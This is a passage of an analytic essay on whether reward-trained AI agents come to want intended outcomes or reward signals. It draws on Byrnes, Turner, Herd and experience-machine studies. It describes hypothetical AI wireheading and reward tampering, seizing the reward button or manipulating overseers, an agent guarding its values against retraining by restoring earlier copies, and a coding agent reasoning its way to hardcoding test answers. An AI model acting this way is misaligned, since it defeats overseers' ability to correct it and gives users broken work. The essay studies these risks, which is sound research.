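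Designers who want generally competent, adaptable agents will select for ones that keep several hypotheses about success open. Cohen's interviewer describes an agent that, like those trained on CoinRun, had always found its target, a star, at the right-hand side of the level. Cohen replies that when the star is on the left, a more capable agent would try whichever goal seemed likelier and change course if the reward was lower than expected. The same habit leads an agent that treats every reward as correct to put the sheet of paper in front of the camera, but it could lead an agent that had to discount false signals during training to check the camera against the box.

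## An agent trained with a reward button

Cohen's agent wants reward from the start, so it puts paper in front of its camera once it works out that doing so brings reward. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an agent whose designers connect its reward to a button on a wall. Unlike Cohen's agent, this one could know all about the button and the wire behind it and still want neither, because it learns facts and acquires desires through separate processes.

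### Learning facts and acquiring desires

Byrnes writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn roughly as he thinks the human brain does. His essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) gives such an agent two learning processes. One updates its world model from what it senses, and the other updates its desires from reward. For example, if someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, you learn a fact but want the same things as before. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you want to do it again.

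The agent's desires are a value function, which scores the situations the agent expects a plan to bring about. When a reward is higher or lower than the value function predicted, the second process adjusts the scores of whatever the agent was perceiving or thinking about. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes this process as a little demon that edits the agent's desires by rules of thumb, without understanding the desires or the world.

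The agent also can't look up how much reward an untried plan would bring. Until it tries the plan, it relies on a value function built from past rewards. It may correctly believe that pressing the button produces a large reward and still not care about the button. Byrnes compares this to drug addiction, which comes from taking a drug, not from merely hearing about it.

To make the agent want the press, Byrnes would have the designers do the following:

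1. Let the agent learn a good deal about the world first, for instance from videos.
2. Weaken or remove its other sources of reward, such as a bonus for curiosity, and perhaps reset its value function to zero.
3. Press the button a few times while the agent watches.
4. Keep their promises about when they will press it, so that the agent trusts them.

The agent has to see the button being pressed because learning readily credits a conspicuous event that reliably comes just before reward. A few presses should be enough, just as one delicious meal is enough to make someone book a table at the same restaurant and work out which bus goes there. The designers can then offer a press in return for work. They might give the agent $100,000 and promise to press the button if, after a year spent checking for law-breaking, they can withdraw $1 billion from the same account.

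Byrnes calls this a terrible plan. It works only until the agent can seize the button or manipulate the people who press it, and he expects a sufficiently capable agent to do so. He studies it because others will be tempted to try it, and because an agent can learn to want a button press much more easily than it can learn to want to be helpful. One commenter was more hopeful about agents that seek reward only within a single training episode, since they might be less likely to scheme for long-term goals.

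### Four links in the chain

Suppose the designers of the tank agent press the button whenever the water is at 20 degrees. Warm water leads to a press, the press sends a current down the wire, and the current raises the number in the agent's reward register. All four normally occur together, but some can occur without the others if someone presses a disconnected button, shorts the wire or overwrites the register while the water is cold.

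| What the agent wants | Is a press of a disconnected button a success? | Is a shorted wire a success? | Is an overwritten register a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water at 20 | No | No | No |
| Button pressed | Yes | No | No |
| Wire live | No | Yes | No |
| Register high | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the first agent has the outcome goal. The other three have signal goals, though Byrnes insists that wanting people to press the button isn't a desire to wirehead. Someone who wants to eat when hungry doesn't thereby want reward, even though eating leads to it. An agent that wants the button pressed can still tamper by forcing someone to press it. Byrnes thinks this agent probably wouldn't also want reward for its own sake, but he doesn't rule it out.

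According to *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the timing of events affects which link the agent comes to want. If credit goes mainly to things that happen just before the reward, the agent is more likely to want the press than the register. Learning may also favour what the agent can sense directly over what it has to infer. Byrnes also describes a "finders keepers" effect, in which the first good predictor of reward tends to keep its credit because, once the agent predicts the reward correctly, there is no error left to learn from.

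### Why the order of experience matters

If we again ignore what comes next, temporal-difference learning moves a value V part of the way towards each reward r. Here it closes half the gap:

V ← V + 0.5(r − V).

Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of 10. An agent that has never pressed it starts with V = 0 for the button, and three presses raise this to 5, 7.5 and 8.75. The agent also values a task at 8, and this value stays the same because the task always gives a reward of 8. At first, the agent does the task instead of pressing the button. It still prefers the task after two presses, but after the third it prefers the button. This can happen even if the agent knew from the start exactly how much reward a press would give.

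How soon the preference changes depends on the speed of learning.

| Share of the gap closed by each press | Value of the button after one press | Presses until the button beats the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 |

An agent that sometimes acts at random may get these presses by accident. If it has a 1 per cent chance of pressing the button at each step, it has about a 92 per cent chance of pressing it fewer than three times in 100 steps, but only a 0.3 per cent chance in 1,000. So an agent that learns to foresee the button's effect on its desires within 100 steps will probably still prefer the task at that point, while one that needs 1,000 steps will almost certainly have changed its preference already.

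We can extend the rule to show how "finders keepers" works. Suppose that when several things precede a reward, the agent's prediction is the sum of their values, and they share each correction equally. After three presses, an agent that doesn't know about the wire gives the press a value of 8.75. It then learns that every press makes a wire live. The press and the wire now share the remaining 1.25, so with further presses their values approach 9.375 and 0.625. An agent that knew about the wire before the first press ends up giving each a value of about 5.

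Now suppose each agent must do work it values at −6 to earn a press, but can short the wire without any work. A press also makes the wire live, so earning one is worth about 10 − 6 = 4 to both agents. Shorting the wire is worth 0.625 to the agent that learned of it late and 5 to the agent that knew of it early. The first agent therefore works for the press and the second shorts the wire, although they now have the same beliefs about buttons and wires.

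A critic argued to Byrnes that a slightly smarter agent would always look one link closer to the reward, moving from videos of the button to the button itself, and then to the wire. Byrnes answered that the agent gets no reward from a video and soon learns that it isn't the real thing. An agent that hasn't tried shorting the wire judges that plan by its existing desire for the press, so the plan looks bad to it. The figures support Byrnes where the agent came to want the press first. They also show how the critic could be right in the long run. When one of two links occurs without the other, the agent gets the reward only if the later link occurred, and each time the agent experiences this, its desires shift towards the register.

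### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022 many researchers assumed that a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning would try to maximise its reward. Alex Turner argued that this doesn't follow. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not be about reward. Suppose people press a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was working out where the rubbish was and how to grip it, so it becomes more inclined to do those things. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button itself would make it keep pressing. But it judges that prospect by its current desires, which are about rubbish, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

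Theorems guarantee that some learning methods find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything. Turner answered that real agents don't, and that an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. In the example above, the button's value stays at 0 as long as nobody presses it.

Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and need no separate world model. Turner also allowed that agents might acquire a weaker, secondary desire for reward. One of the premises was that, early in training, an agent has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner has since given up that premise, because a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary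 training won't produce it spontaneously.

When a reader asked how this fits with the button, Byrnes replied that Turner denies that an agent must come to want the press, while Byrnes claims that designers can make it want the press. Both claims can be true, and Byrnes describes a setup that would keep the agent from wanting the press. The designers hide the button, pause the agent after it sends an email, grade the email and restart the agent with the reward already delivered. Sending a good email then feels satisfying to the agent, as swallowing food does to a hungry person.

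The reader preferred an agent like that, because one that works only for reward would rather steal the reward. Byrnes agreed, but thinks such an agent is harder to build than it looks. Graders reward what they can see, so the agent may learn to value seeming to complete the task, and to dislike being caught misbehaving more than misbehaving itself. If the tank's designers hid the button, the agent would be less likely to want it pressed, but could still end up wanting water that looks warm to whoever checks it.

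### Turner's diamond story

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner tells a story about how training might produce an agent whose desire for a large number of diamonds survives reflection. Because the goal is diamonds, Turner doesn't have to say what humans value. Many of the story's details are invented.

The AI first learns ordinary concepts, including that of a diamond, from a large body of data and by imitating people. Next, the designers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. They do this before the AI knows enough about its training to fake its preferences. They then give it harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess, that each end near a diamond. Turner uses the word *shard* for an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Every task strengthens the AI's diamond shard,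 while only mazes strengthen its shard for solving mazes.

Eventually the agent can predict how more training would change it. If diamonds still dominate its decisions, it protects that preference by testing changes on a copy of itself and restoring an earlier version if its values have drifted. By then it also has other shards, including one for power, a weak one for human approval and one for a high number in its old reward register. These can interfere with each other. The agent might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss a chance to acquire 100 distant ones, when it could have acquired those first and looked afterwards. To avoid such losses, the shards settle on a single utility function, which Turner calls a "values handshake".

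In this story, then, self-modification does turn a loose set of drives into one definite goal. The goal concerns the outcome because the diamond shard happens to be the strongest when the handshake takes place. Had the designers let the reward shard grow first, the same process could have produced an agent devoted to its register. (The AI in the story also kills everyone, which Turner allows for the sake of the exercise.)

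One critic replied that a drive's strength is a poor guide to whether it survives reflection. People may strongly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet the unease may be what they endorse on reflection. The critic also expected training to leave the agent with desires for glittering things or for being near diamonds. Turner answered that a strong diamond shard would weigh against adopting any utility function that the agent expected to produce few diamonds. This is a good reply if the shard is definitely about diamonds. If it were indeterminate between diamonds and whatever looks like a diamond to the agent's camera, it would not clearly weigh against a utility function about the camera.

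Another reader noted that the story relies heavily on early lessons shaping later ones. The reader suspected that this effect shrinks in very large networks, because each update changes them less, but was unsure, since such networks also train on more data. If the effect does shrink, starting the training with diamonds would help less than Turner hopes.

### How an agent can protect its present desires

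Turner's agent guards its desires by controlling its own updates. It could also avoid experiences that would change those desires by leaving some new actions untried. Byrnes calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*. For example, he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted.

The agent described earlier values its task at 8 and the untried button at 0. Omohundro's argument for preserving goals implies that it will avoid the button if it foresees that three presses would make it abandon the task. It might also lower its own learning rate, or give itself a way to inspect each change to its desires before the change takes effect.

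Whether designers should welcome this depends on what the agent already wants. After three presses, an agent could use the same precaution to avoid lessons that would bring it back to the task. An agent also won't necessarily resist every change. Byrnes writes in his earlier essay that he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children.

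An agent with an indeterminate goal has more trouble with this. Suppose it has always treated warm water and a button press as a single event, and wants that event. It can foresee that presses when the water is cold would turn this into a desire for the press alone. But its present desire doesn't settle whether that change would corrupt its goal or clarify it, so it has no definite reason to avoid or seek those presses.

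### Sculpting desires too much or too little

Designers could also limit the agent's learning of desires. Byrnes calls this learning "sculpting", and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that it goes wrong in different ways depending on how long it lasts. If it lasts too long, the agent's desires come to fit the reward function closely, including its mistakes. An agent rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to get it by kidnapping the families of the people who give it.

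If the designers stop too early, the result depends on the path the agent took. In the button example, freezing the values after the second press gives an agent that always prefers the task, and freezing them after the third gives one that always prefers the button. Byrnes worries less about this path dependence than about concept extrapolation, the problem Armstrong raised for agents whose model of the world changes.

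If a new technology allowed an action that was helpful in some ways but not others, a person would keep consulting their own reactions until they reached a view. A frozen agent that wants to be helpful has no such reactions, and Byrnes isn't sure what it would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace "helpful" with newer concepts that it doesn't care about.

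He adds that designers are likely to underestimate this problem. When people ask whether some strange future would count as "human flourishing", they are partly asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept seems to apply correctly to new cases. One commenter thought this too pessimistic, because language models already reason about unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions absorbed from human culture. Byrnes agreed that current language models are basically fine, and he thinks this is because they imitate people. He expects reinforcement learning to influence later systems more.

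Stopping all sculpting at a well-chosen moment would work if the agent learned the intended desire before the exploits, but Byrnes doubts that it does. An agent may learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because it can observe someone's annoyance directly. A reader of the essay added that there may be no good time to stop, since one agent can have both problems at once.

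Designers might do better to pause only some of the learning. Byrnes suggests that human compassion works this way. In his account, the brain learns what another person's distress is like when people are present, and stops updating that knowledge when they are absent. This lets us care about someone far away without gradually learning that their suffering has no effect on us.

The tank's designers could likewise let the agent's desires change only while they are measuring the water by hand. Warming the probe at night might still raise the number in the register, but it would no longer teach the agent to like warming it. The agent would carry any mistake from those supervised sessions into everything else it did. Byrnes offers no general solution, and *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, which announces a revision of his longer series on the subject, still presents aligning such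 systems as an unsolved problem centred on designing the reward function.

### Whether a reflective agent would keep wanting the press

So far the agent with the button has compared its desires without asking whether it should have them. Readers of *Reward button alignment* asked what would happen once it did. One pointed out that people addicted to drugs often wish they didn't want the drug. A capable agent might similarly see its desire for the button press as foreign to its other goals and remove it. The desire might also generalise oddly, for instance to the mental state that a press causes, or to an extreme version of that state that no press ever produces.

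Byrnes replied that addicts disown their cravings because they have many other drives, and that his second condition removes these. He compares the result to clinical depression, in which music, friends and curiosity lose their appeal, except that the button keeps its appeal. An agent with no other desires would have no reason to disown its desire for the button. But the designers would have to remove all the other desires. If a desire for the task survived at a value of 8, the agent would be in much the same position as the addict, and could either disown its desire for the button or keep it.

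Byrnes relies on his agent's continual learning to correct odd generalisations. Suppose the agent starts to want any red button pressed and values this at 8.75. Someone presses a red button that isn't connected to anything, and no reward follows. After three such presses, the value has fallen to about 1.1. Byrnes expects the agent to learn quickly that only the real button satisfies it.

This removes only those generalisations that fail to bring reward. If the agent builds its own button and connects it properly to its reward channel, every press brings a reward of 10 and the new desire grows. Byrnes accepts this and would try to prevent it by keeping the agent away from its own code. He also quotes a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to reward an AI with secret strings of numbers created before the AI was. The AI could not produce these strings itself, and its operators could destroy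 them if it tried to seize them. Byrnes considers this only slightly better than a button on a wall.

The correction to the agent's values also comes only after it has carried out a plan, which it chose by extending its existing values to a new situation. That does little harm if the plan was to press the wrong red button, but if the plan was to switch off its own learning, no correction follows. Partly for this reason, Byrnes can't say what the agent would do if it gained power over people. It might force them to press the button, drug them so that they want to press it, or build a robot to press it for them.

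Another commenter wondered whether the agent would endorse only the press, or also the subgoals it had used to predict presses. Suppose a press is worth 10, a person always walks up to the button one step before pressing it, and the agent discounts rewards by a tenth for each step of delay. The agent then learns to assign a value of 9 to seeing someone walk towards the button. This prediction is accurate, so further learning doesn't change it. When the agent examines itself, it finds a 10 attached to the press and a 9 attached to the walk. It could read the 9 as a prediction that a press is coming, or as a sign that it likes to see people walk towards the button. If it chose the second reading and then stopped its own learning, it would still want people to walk towards the button even after someone had disconnected the button.

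## People who reflect on pleasure, drugs and the experience machine

People are the only agents known both to learn from reward and to reflect on what they have learned to want. Pleasure and relief shape our habits roughly as reward shapes a trained network, although pleasure may not be the exact signal the brain learns from. We can ask whether we want the things that gave us pleasure or only the pleasure. If people reliably settled that question one way, that would be some evidence about what an artificial agent might do.

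### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give its user any experience. You float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain through electrodes, so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your next two years of experiences from a large library, and once inside you believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. In a 1989 version, the choice covers the rest of your life.

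Nozick thought we would refuse to enter the experience machine because we want to do certain things, not merely to experience doing them. He thought we also want to be a certain sort of person, and that there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the machine is brave or kind. He also objected that the machine confines its user to a world that people made up. He then imagined other machines to answer these objections, including one that gives you any character you like and one that produces any result in the world that you would have produced. He suspected that we would still decline to use them, because we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

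Nozick's target was hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, in which most people value reality and the best explanation is that reality is valuable. The comparison with artificial agents requires only the claim about what people want. Someone who wants to have written a novel has an outcome goal, while someone who wants the experience of having written one has a signal goal. The machine produces pleasure by feeding the user false evidence, much as Cohen's agent tampers with its evidence by holding paper in front of the camera.

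### What people choose

Dan Weijers put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. But they often gave reasons other than valuing reality. About a third of those who refused the machine had rejected part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities, or thought it would be depressing to come out of the machine every two years.

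Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) had already reversed the question by asking participants to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along. *a response to experience machine* (2022) reproduces the wording, in which an official apologises because the machine was meant for someone else, and offers a choice between going back to real life and staying connected with no memory of the conversation. De Brigard varied what real life would be like, and 24 American students answered each of the first three versions below. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for those three, and Weijers gives the figure for the fourth.

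| What the participant hears about real life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| You are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Nothing | 54% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| It is nothing like the life you know | 41% |

If people cared about reality as much as Nozick supposed, far more of them should have chosen to unplug. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving whatever life they have, real or not, an aversion psychologists call *status quo bias*. He defends this view again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding that aversion to risk may also play a part. The samples are very small, though. The difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student, and with only 24 answers, the true figure for the 54 per cent result could easily be between about 35 and 73 per cent.

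Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that unplugging also means losing everyone you know. Nozick's scenario leaves it largely unclear whether plugging in would end your relationships. Smith tested a more varied group from two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine when reality meant starting again. They may have chosen this out of a sensible wish to keep their friends rather than bias.

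Weijers tried to remove these distortions with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and participants say which would be best for him, ignoring the effect on anyone else. Of about 80 students, 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's original scenario.

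It is less clear which change made the difference. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 percentage points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to balancing the status quo. But balancing the status quo seems to have had almost no effect in the data behind the published paper (p = 0.457), though it raised support for the machine from 48 to 60 per cent in an earlier run. So status quo bias may explain less of the shift than the other two changes do.

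In all these stories, the machine offers much more pleasure than reality. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) therefore changes the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Rowland thinks many people value both reality and pleasure but give more weight to pleasure. This would also explain why De Brigard's participants avoided a real life in prison so much more than one in Monaco.

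The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, and that they gave up nothing by choosing reality. Even a convinced hedonist should then choose reality, since hedonism might be wrong. Rowland replies to the first objection that only one of the 73 participants said the choice made no difference. The second objection seems right, but it weakens what the result shows about the strength of the preference, not about whether people have one. To measure that strength, an experimenter has to make people give something up for reality, as with the price of heating the tank.

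Weijers's later study asked 140 Americans recruited online whether they would enter a machine that offered a vastly more enjoyable life without illness or disability, and 42 per cent said yes. A second group of 101 also read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. They would never meet these people again, but the machine would simulate improved versions of them. Of this group, 68 per cent said yes. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes that people care more about continuing their relationships than about reality. At least some of what looked like a preference for reality was apparently a preference for staying with particular people.

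### Pills and pure pleasure

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 per cent of participants accepted an experience machine and 53 per cent accepted a more familiar offer, a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so they can take it without giving up contact with reality.

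The pill is closer to wireheading than Nozick's machine is, because it acts on pleasure directly without changing the evidence about the world. Someone who takes it can still see that her novel is bad, although she feels as if it were good. If the figures are a fair guide, many people who object to being deceived don't much mind getting pleasure they haven't earned.

People do mind when pleasure replaces everything else. In 2021, Inglis described a machine that produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no simulated world, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether a future with every sentient being attached to one would be good and worth aiming for. Only 5.3 per cent said yes. The question was about everyone's future, so moral objections may have lowered the figure. Still, people may be willing to tamper with their own reward as long as they can keep pursuing their other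 goals.

### Whether the question produces the preference

These answers could reveal preferences people already had, or people could be forming the preferences as they answer. The large swings suggest that the question at least partly shapes the preferences, since whether the scenario is about a stranger named Boris or about yourself shouldn't affect whether reality is worth having. *AI Goals Forecast* gives a reason to expect this. Kokotajlo (2025), a forecaster of AI development, observes there that friends who profess the same values often disagree about strange cases in a philosophy class, and that the same student might answer differently after seeing a different film the day before. People's goals may be stable only in familiar circumstances.

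But a person with completely definite preferences can also give different answers to Nozick and De Brigard, for example if she values reality at 5, the machine's pleasures at 4 and keeping her present life at 3.

| Where she is now | Value of reality | Value of the machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reality | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 | Reality |
| In the machine | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Machine |
| Losing her present life either way | 5 | 4 | Reality |

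She prefers reality in both cases, but she stays where she starts because her attachment to the life she has outweighs that preference. Someone whose preference between reality and pleasure was indeterminate might also stay where they start, because they would have no reason to move.

These two people are hard to tell apart in the surveys, because in most surveys each participant saw only one version of the thought experiment. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018) is an exception. It compared philosophers' answers across several versions and found them almost as inconsistent as other people's. Some respondents refused the machine for themselves but advised a stranger to enter. That is better evidence of an open preference, though those respondents may have been thinking about their own families and not the stranger's.

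Consistent answers wouldn't settle the matter either. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) discusses experiments in which people who had just thought about the digits of their social security number offered very different prices for a bottle of wine. Such influences can persist through later decisions, a pattern known as *coherent arbitrariness*. A preference that began as an accident can therefore look like one the person always had. To detect this, an experimenter would have to observe people before they first face the question. Unlike the tank agent, people can't be copied and retested from the same starting point.

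### The same craving, endorsed and disowned

Nozick noted that people disagree about psychoactive drugs because some see them as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality. People can also disagree about a craving they share, as two addicts do in Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). The unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to stop, and wants the desire to stop to be the one that moves him. He takes the drug anyway. The willing addict has the same physical craving but is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it began to fade.

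The willing and unwilling addicts have equally strong cravings, but only the willing addict's is reflectively stable. Frankfurt also describes a *wanton*, who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. A wanton tank agent might never ask whether it should want warm water or a high reading. It would act on its strongest impulse, and its goal would stay indeterminate.

The first two addicts presumably differ because of what else they want. If an addict is losing a marriage and a career he cares about because of the drug, he has a reason to disown the craving.

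In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about one's desires is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person really wants. We could ask whether the unwilling addict endorses his wish to stop, then whether he endorses that endorsement, and so on. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series by committing himself decisively to one side. If that is right, some reflection ends in a decision rather than the discovery of an existing goal. For an agent with an open goal, the commitment might make the goal definite, but Frankfurt's account doesn't specify which commitment the agent should make.

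### Learning where a desire came from

Perhaps the agent could decide by asking how it came to have each desire. Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments of this kind in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it. Philosophers call such a discovery an *undercutting defeater*.

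An evolutionary debunking argument treats values in the same way. It concludes that some of our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them, and selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, whether or not it is good. Some of these arguments target all moral values, and others only a few, such as our belief in retribution. Dale and Saad stress that philosophers dispute all of these arguments.

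In the case of the experience machine, if the argument discredits the wish for contact with reality because of that wish's origin, it seems to discredit the wish for pleasure equally. Selection presumably gave us a dislike of being deceived because deceived animals missed food and mates, and it presumably gave us pleasure because pleasure led animals to the same things.

Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure determines how all our desires form, so even people who refuse the experience machine are moved by pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this relies on unconscious desires for which there is no proof. The argument also has a gap. Even if pleasure taught someone to want true friends, she may now want friends and not pleasure. Turner's robot could likewise learn from a reward button to care about rubbish.

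The origin of a desire matters only if the desire involves a claim that could be mistaken. Someone who thinks revenge is just may reconsider after learning that the desire for it evolved because it deterred enemies. But people who learn that they like sugar because their ancestors needed calories haven't made a mistake, and can go on liking it. Similarly, a tank agent that simply wants a reading of 20 can learn all about its training and still want that reading. An agent that treats reward as evidence of value would have to care about how it was trained, because that affects how reliable the evidence is.

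Dale and Saad show that the origin of our attitudes may count against our moral beliefs even if, as some philosophers hold, moral facts depend on those attitudes. Suppose that what is wrong is whatever we would condemn after reflecting in a certain way with full information. A person believes that wasting food is always wrong, but because of certain facts about evolution, this reflection would eliminate the belief. Evidence for those facts is then evidence against the belief.

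For the tank agent, debunking doesn't obviously favour the water or the reading, since the same rewards produced its inclination towards both. Unlike evolution, the agent's training had designers, who meant it to pursue the water. If the agent cared what they intended, it could use this to settle its goal. However, Dale and Saad warn that an AI might instead distrust its values because people had deliberately instilled them, as children sometimes reject their parents' religion.

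Dale and Saad also describe *value tampering*, in which an agent seeks out the debunking arguments most likely to leave it with values it would prefer to have, perhaps because they are easier to satisfy. Wireheading is the extreme case. A well-chosen sequence of arguments might leave the agent with unacceptable goals even if each argument alone would not. They therefore think it safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much in response to debunking arguments.

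### How far the human case carries over

Kokotajlo cites people as a reason to doubt that a trained AI would pursue reward. He writes that most people aren't obsessed with their own reinforcement, and that the closest exceptions are drug addicts and egoists who put their own happiness first. He gives no data for this, but it fits ordinary experience. He still put the chance that reinforcement would feature prominently in a hypothetical advanced AI's goals at 50 per cent, while two colleagues put it at 5 and 20 per cent. He also considers companies, and suggests that most of them do pursue short-term profit, power or reputation, even when their mission statements name other goals.

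In the human case, the counterpart of the intended goal is leaving descendants, which selection favoured but few people make their main aim. Most people want things like friends, a good reputation or a better world, which tended to go along with both reward and descendants. So if the analogy holds, a trained agent may well want something other than its reward, but not necessarily what its designers wanted. The tank agent, for example, might come to care about keeping the heater running.

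Artificial agents also differ from people in several ways that could change the result. Probably the most important is that people have many innate drives, which Byrnes also cited to explain why addicts disown their cravings. An agent trained on a single reward may have nothing comparable. Weijers's 2018 survey contains a hint that other drives affect the choice. Participants who had felt depressed more of the time in the past week were more likely to accept the machine, as we might expect if their other pursuits had lost some of their appeal. But he tested many variables without correcting for their number, so the link may be a coincidence.

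Social training also gives us a reason to refuse, because other people depend on us and disapprove if we give up everything for a drug. When Weijers's participants read that their families had already gone, most accepted the machine. An agent that had never been attached to anyone would lack this reason, so we should expect it to tamper more readily than people do.

People also have only limited control over their own reward. Drugs wear off, damage health and cost money, and most people who avoid heroin have never tried it. In James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiments, which Dale and Saad cite in connection with wireheading, rats with electrodes in their brains repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. People may show restraint partly because they have no such lever. An agent that discovered an easy way to control its reward during training could learn to want that control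 before it had a chance to reflect.

If Frankfurt's unwilling addict could edit his own desires, he would remove his craving, and the willing addict would make sure his never faded. Editing would make the conclusion each reached on reflection much harder to reverse, but wouldn't change it. Someone who drifts into a bad habit at twenty may think better of it at forty, because other desires survive and circumstances change. An agent that had deleted its competing desires would have none left that could lead it to change its mind.

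## A language model that asks what its goal is

A language model can put questions about its own goals into words. It is trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks, and many current models write out their reasoning before they act. In the September 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd describes how a well-behaved model might reason its way to a different goal just by doing its job carefully.

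Herd's imaginary agent, SuperClaude, is roughly as capable as a smart, focused person and has some long-term memory. Its makers trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Herd assumes it has no hidden motive when it starts work.

### How ordinary work leads to the question

SuperClaude is collecting reviews of a product and has split the job into smaller tasks, such as separating real reviews from fake ones. When it finishes a task, it asks why it was doing that task, so that it can decide what to do next. The answer is always the goal one level up, and eventually that is the user's request. It might then hand over the results. But it might also ask why it was following the request, since an agent that misunderstands the goal above its current one can waste effort. Herd thinks it is reasonable to expect that the agent will usually stop at the request, but not that it always will.

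The request is in the prompt, but nobody has written down any goal above it. The agent's tendency to act on requests exists only in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. To work out what its goal is, the agent has to interpret its own habits. Herd thinks any goal stored this way is bound to be somewhat vague, though he says the range of valid interpretations may be limited.

The agent can test an interpretation of its goal by imagining cases. A person asked for five dollars may wonder what they would do if they were asked a hundred more times. SuperClaude might wonder what its goals would imply if it ran the world. Training never covered that case, so the answer depends on how its habits happen to generalise. It might decide that being harmless means forcing people to be safe. It might also decide that it has only ever followed suggestions from earlier in its context,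 rather than instructions, and that it can write those suggestions itself.

Memory then carries the conclusion into later tasks. A model without memory starts its next task from the same weights, so its earlier reflection has no effect. If SuperClaude saves a note about what it really wants, it starts later tasks with that note.

Herd doesn't predict which conclusion the agent will reach. Some on his list are benign, such as that its goal is to be helpful in the way its creators intended. He mostly uses "top-level goal" to mean whatever the agent decides to treat as one. He allows that there may be a deeper truth about it, in which case we might be able to predict what a very intelligent system would conclude. That would hold if the goal were underdetermined, but if it is indeterminate, the conclusion could depend on which case the agent imagined first.

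### A coding agent and two tests

Suppose developers train a coding agent by giving it programming tasks and rewarding it whenever its code passes every test. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output. The tests are nearly always thorough, so code that passes them nearly always works. The outcome goal is working software, and the signal goal is passing tests.

A user now asks the agent to repair a function that calculates delivery dates, and supplies two tests. The agent could repair the calculation. It could also *hardcode* the answers, which means adding lines that return the right dates for the two orders in the tests and leave every other order wrong. Before choosing, it asks why it is trying to make the tests pass. It might reason like this:

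1. I want these tests to pass because the user asked for a function that passes them.
2. The user wrote them to find out whether the dates are right.
3. The dates matter because customers will plan around them.
4. If I hardcode two answers, the tests will pass and the customers will get wrong dates.
5. The user would not call that a repair.
6. So my goal is working software, and the tests are evidence of it.

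Or it might reason like this:

1. I want these tests to pass because training rewarded me when tests passed.
2. Some of the code I wrote then must have had faults that no test caught, and it earned the reward anyway.
3. When a test was itself wrong, correct code earned nothing.
4. My habits are what that process left behind.
5. "Working software" is how people describe the result when the tests are good.
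6. So my goal is passing tests, and users are where tests come from.

Every factual claim in both lists could be true. The agent that concludes its goal is working software assumes that its goal is whatever purpose the subtask served in the user's plans, while the agent that concludes its goal is passing tests assumes that its goal is whatever training rewarded. The facts about tests and training don't establish either assumption. Philosophers who disagree about what the frog's visual state represents make much the same choice.

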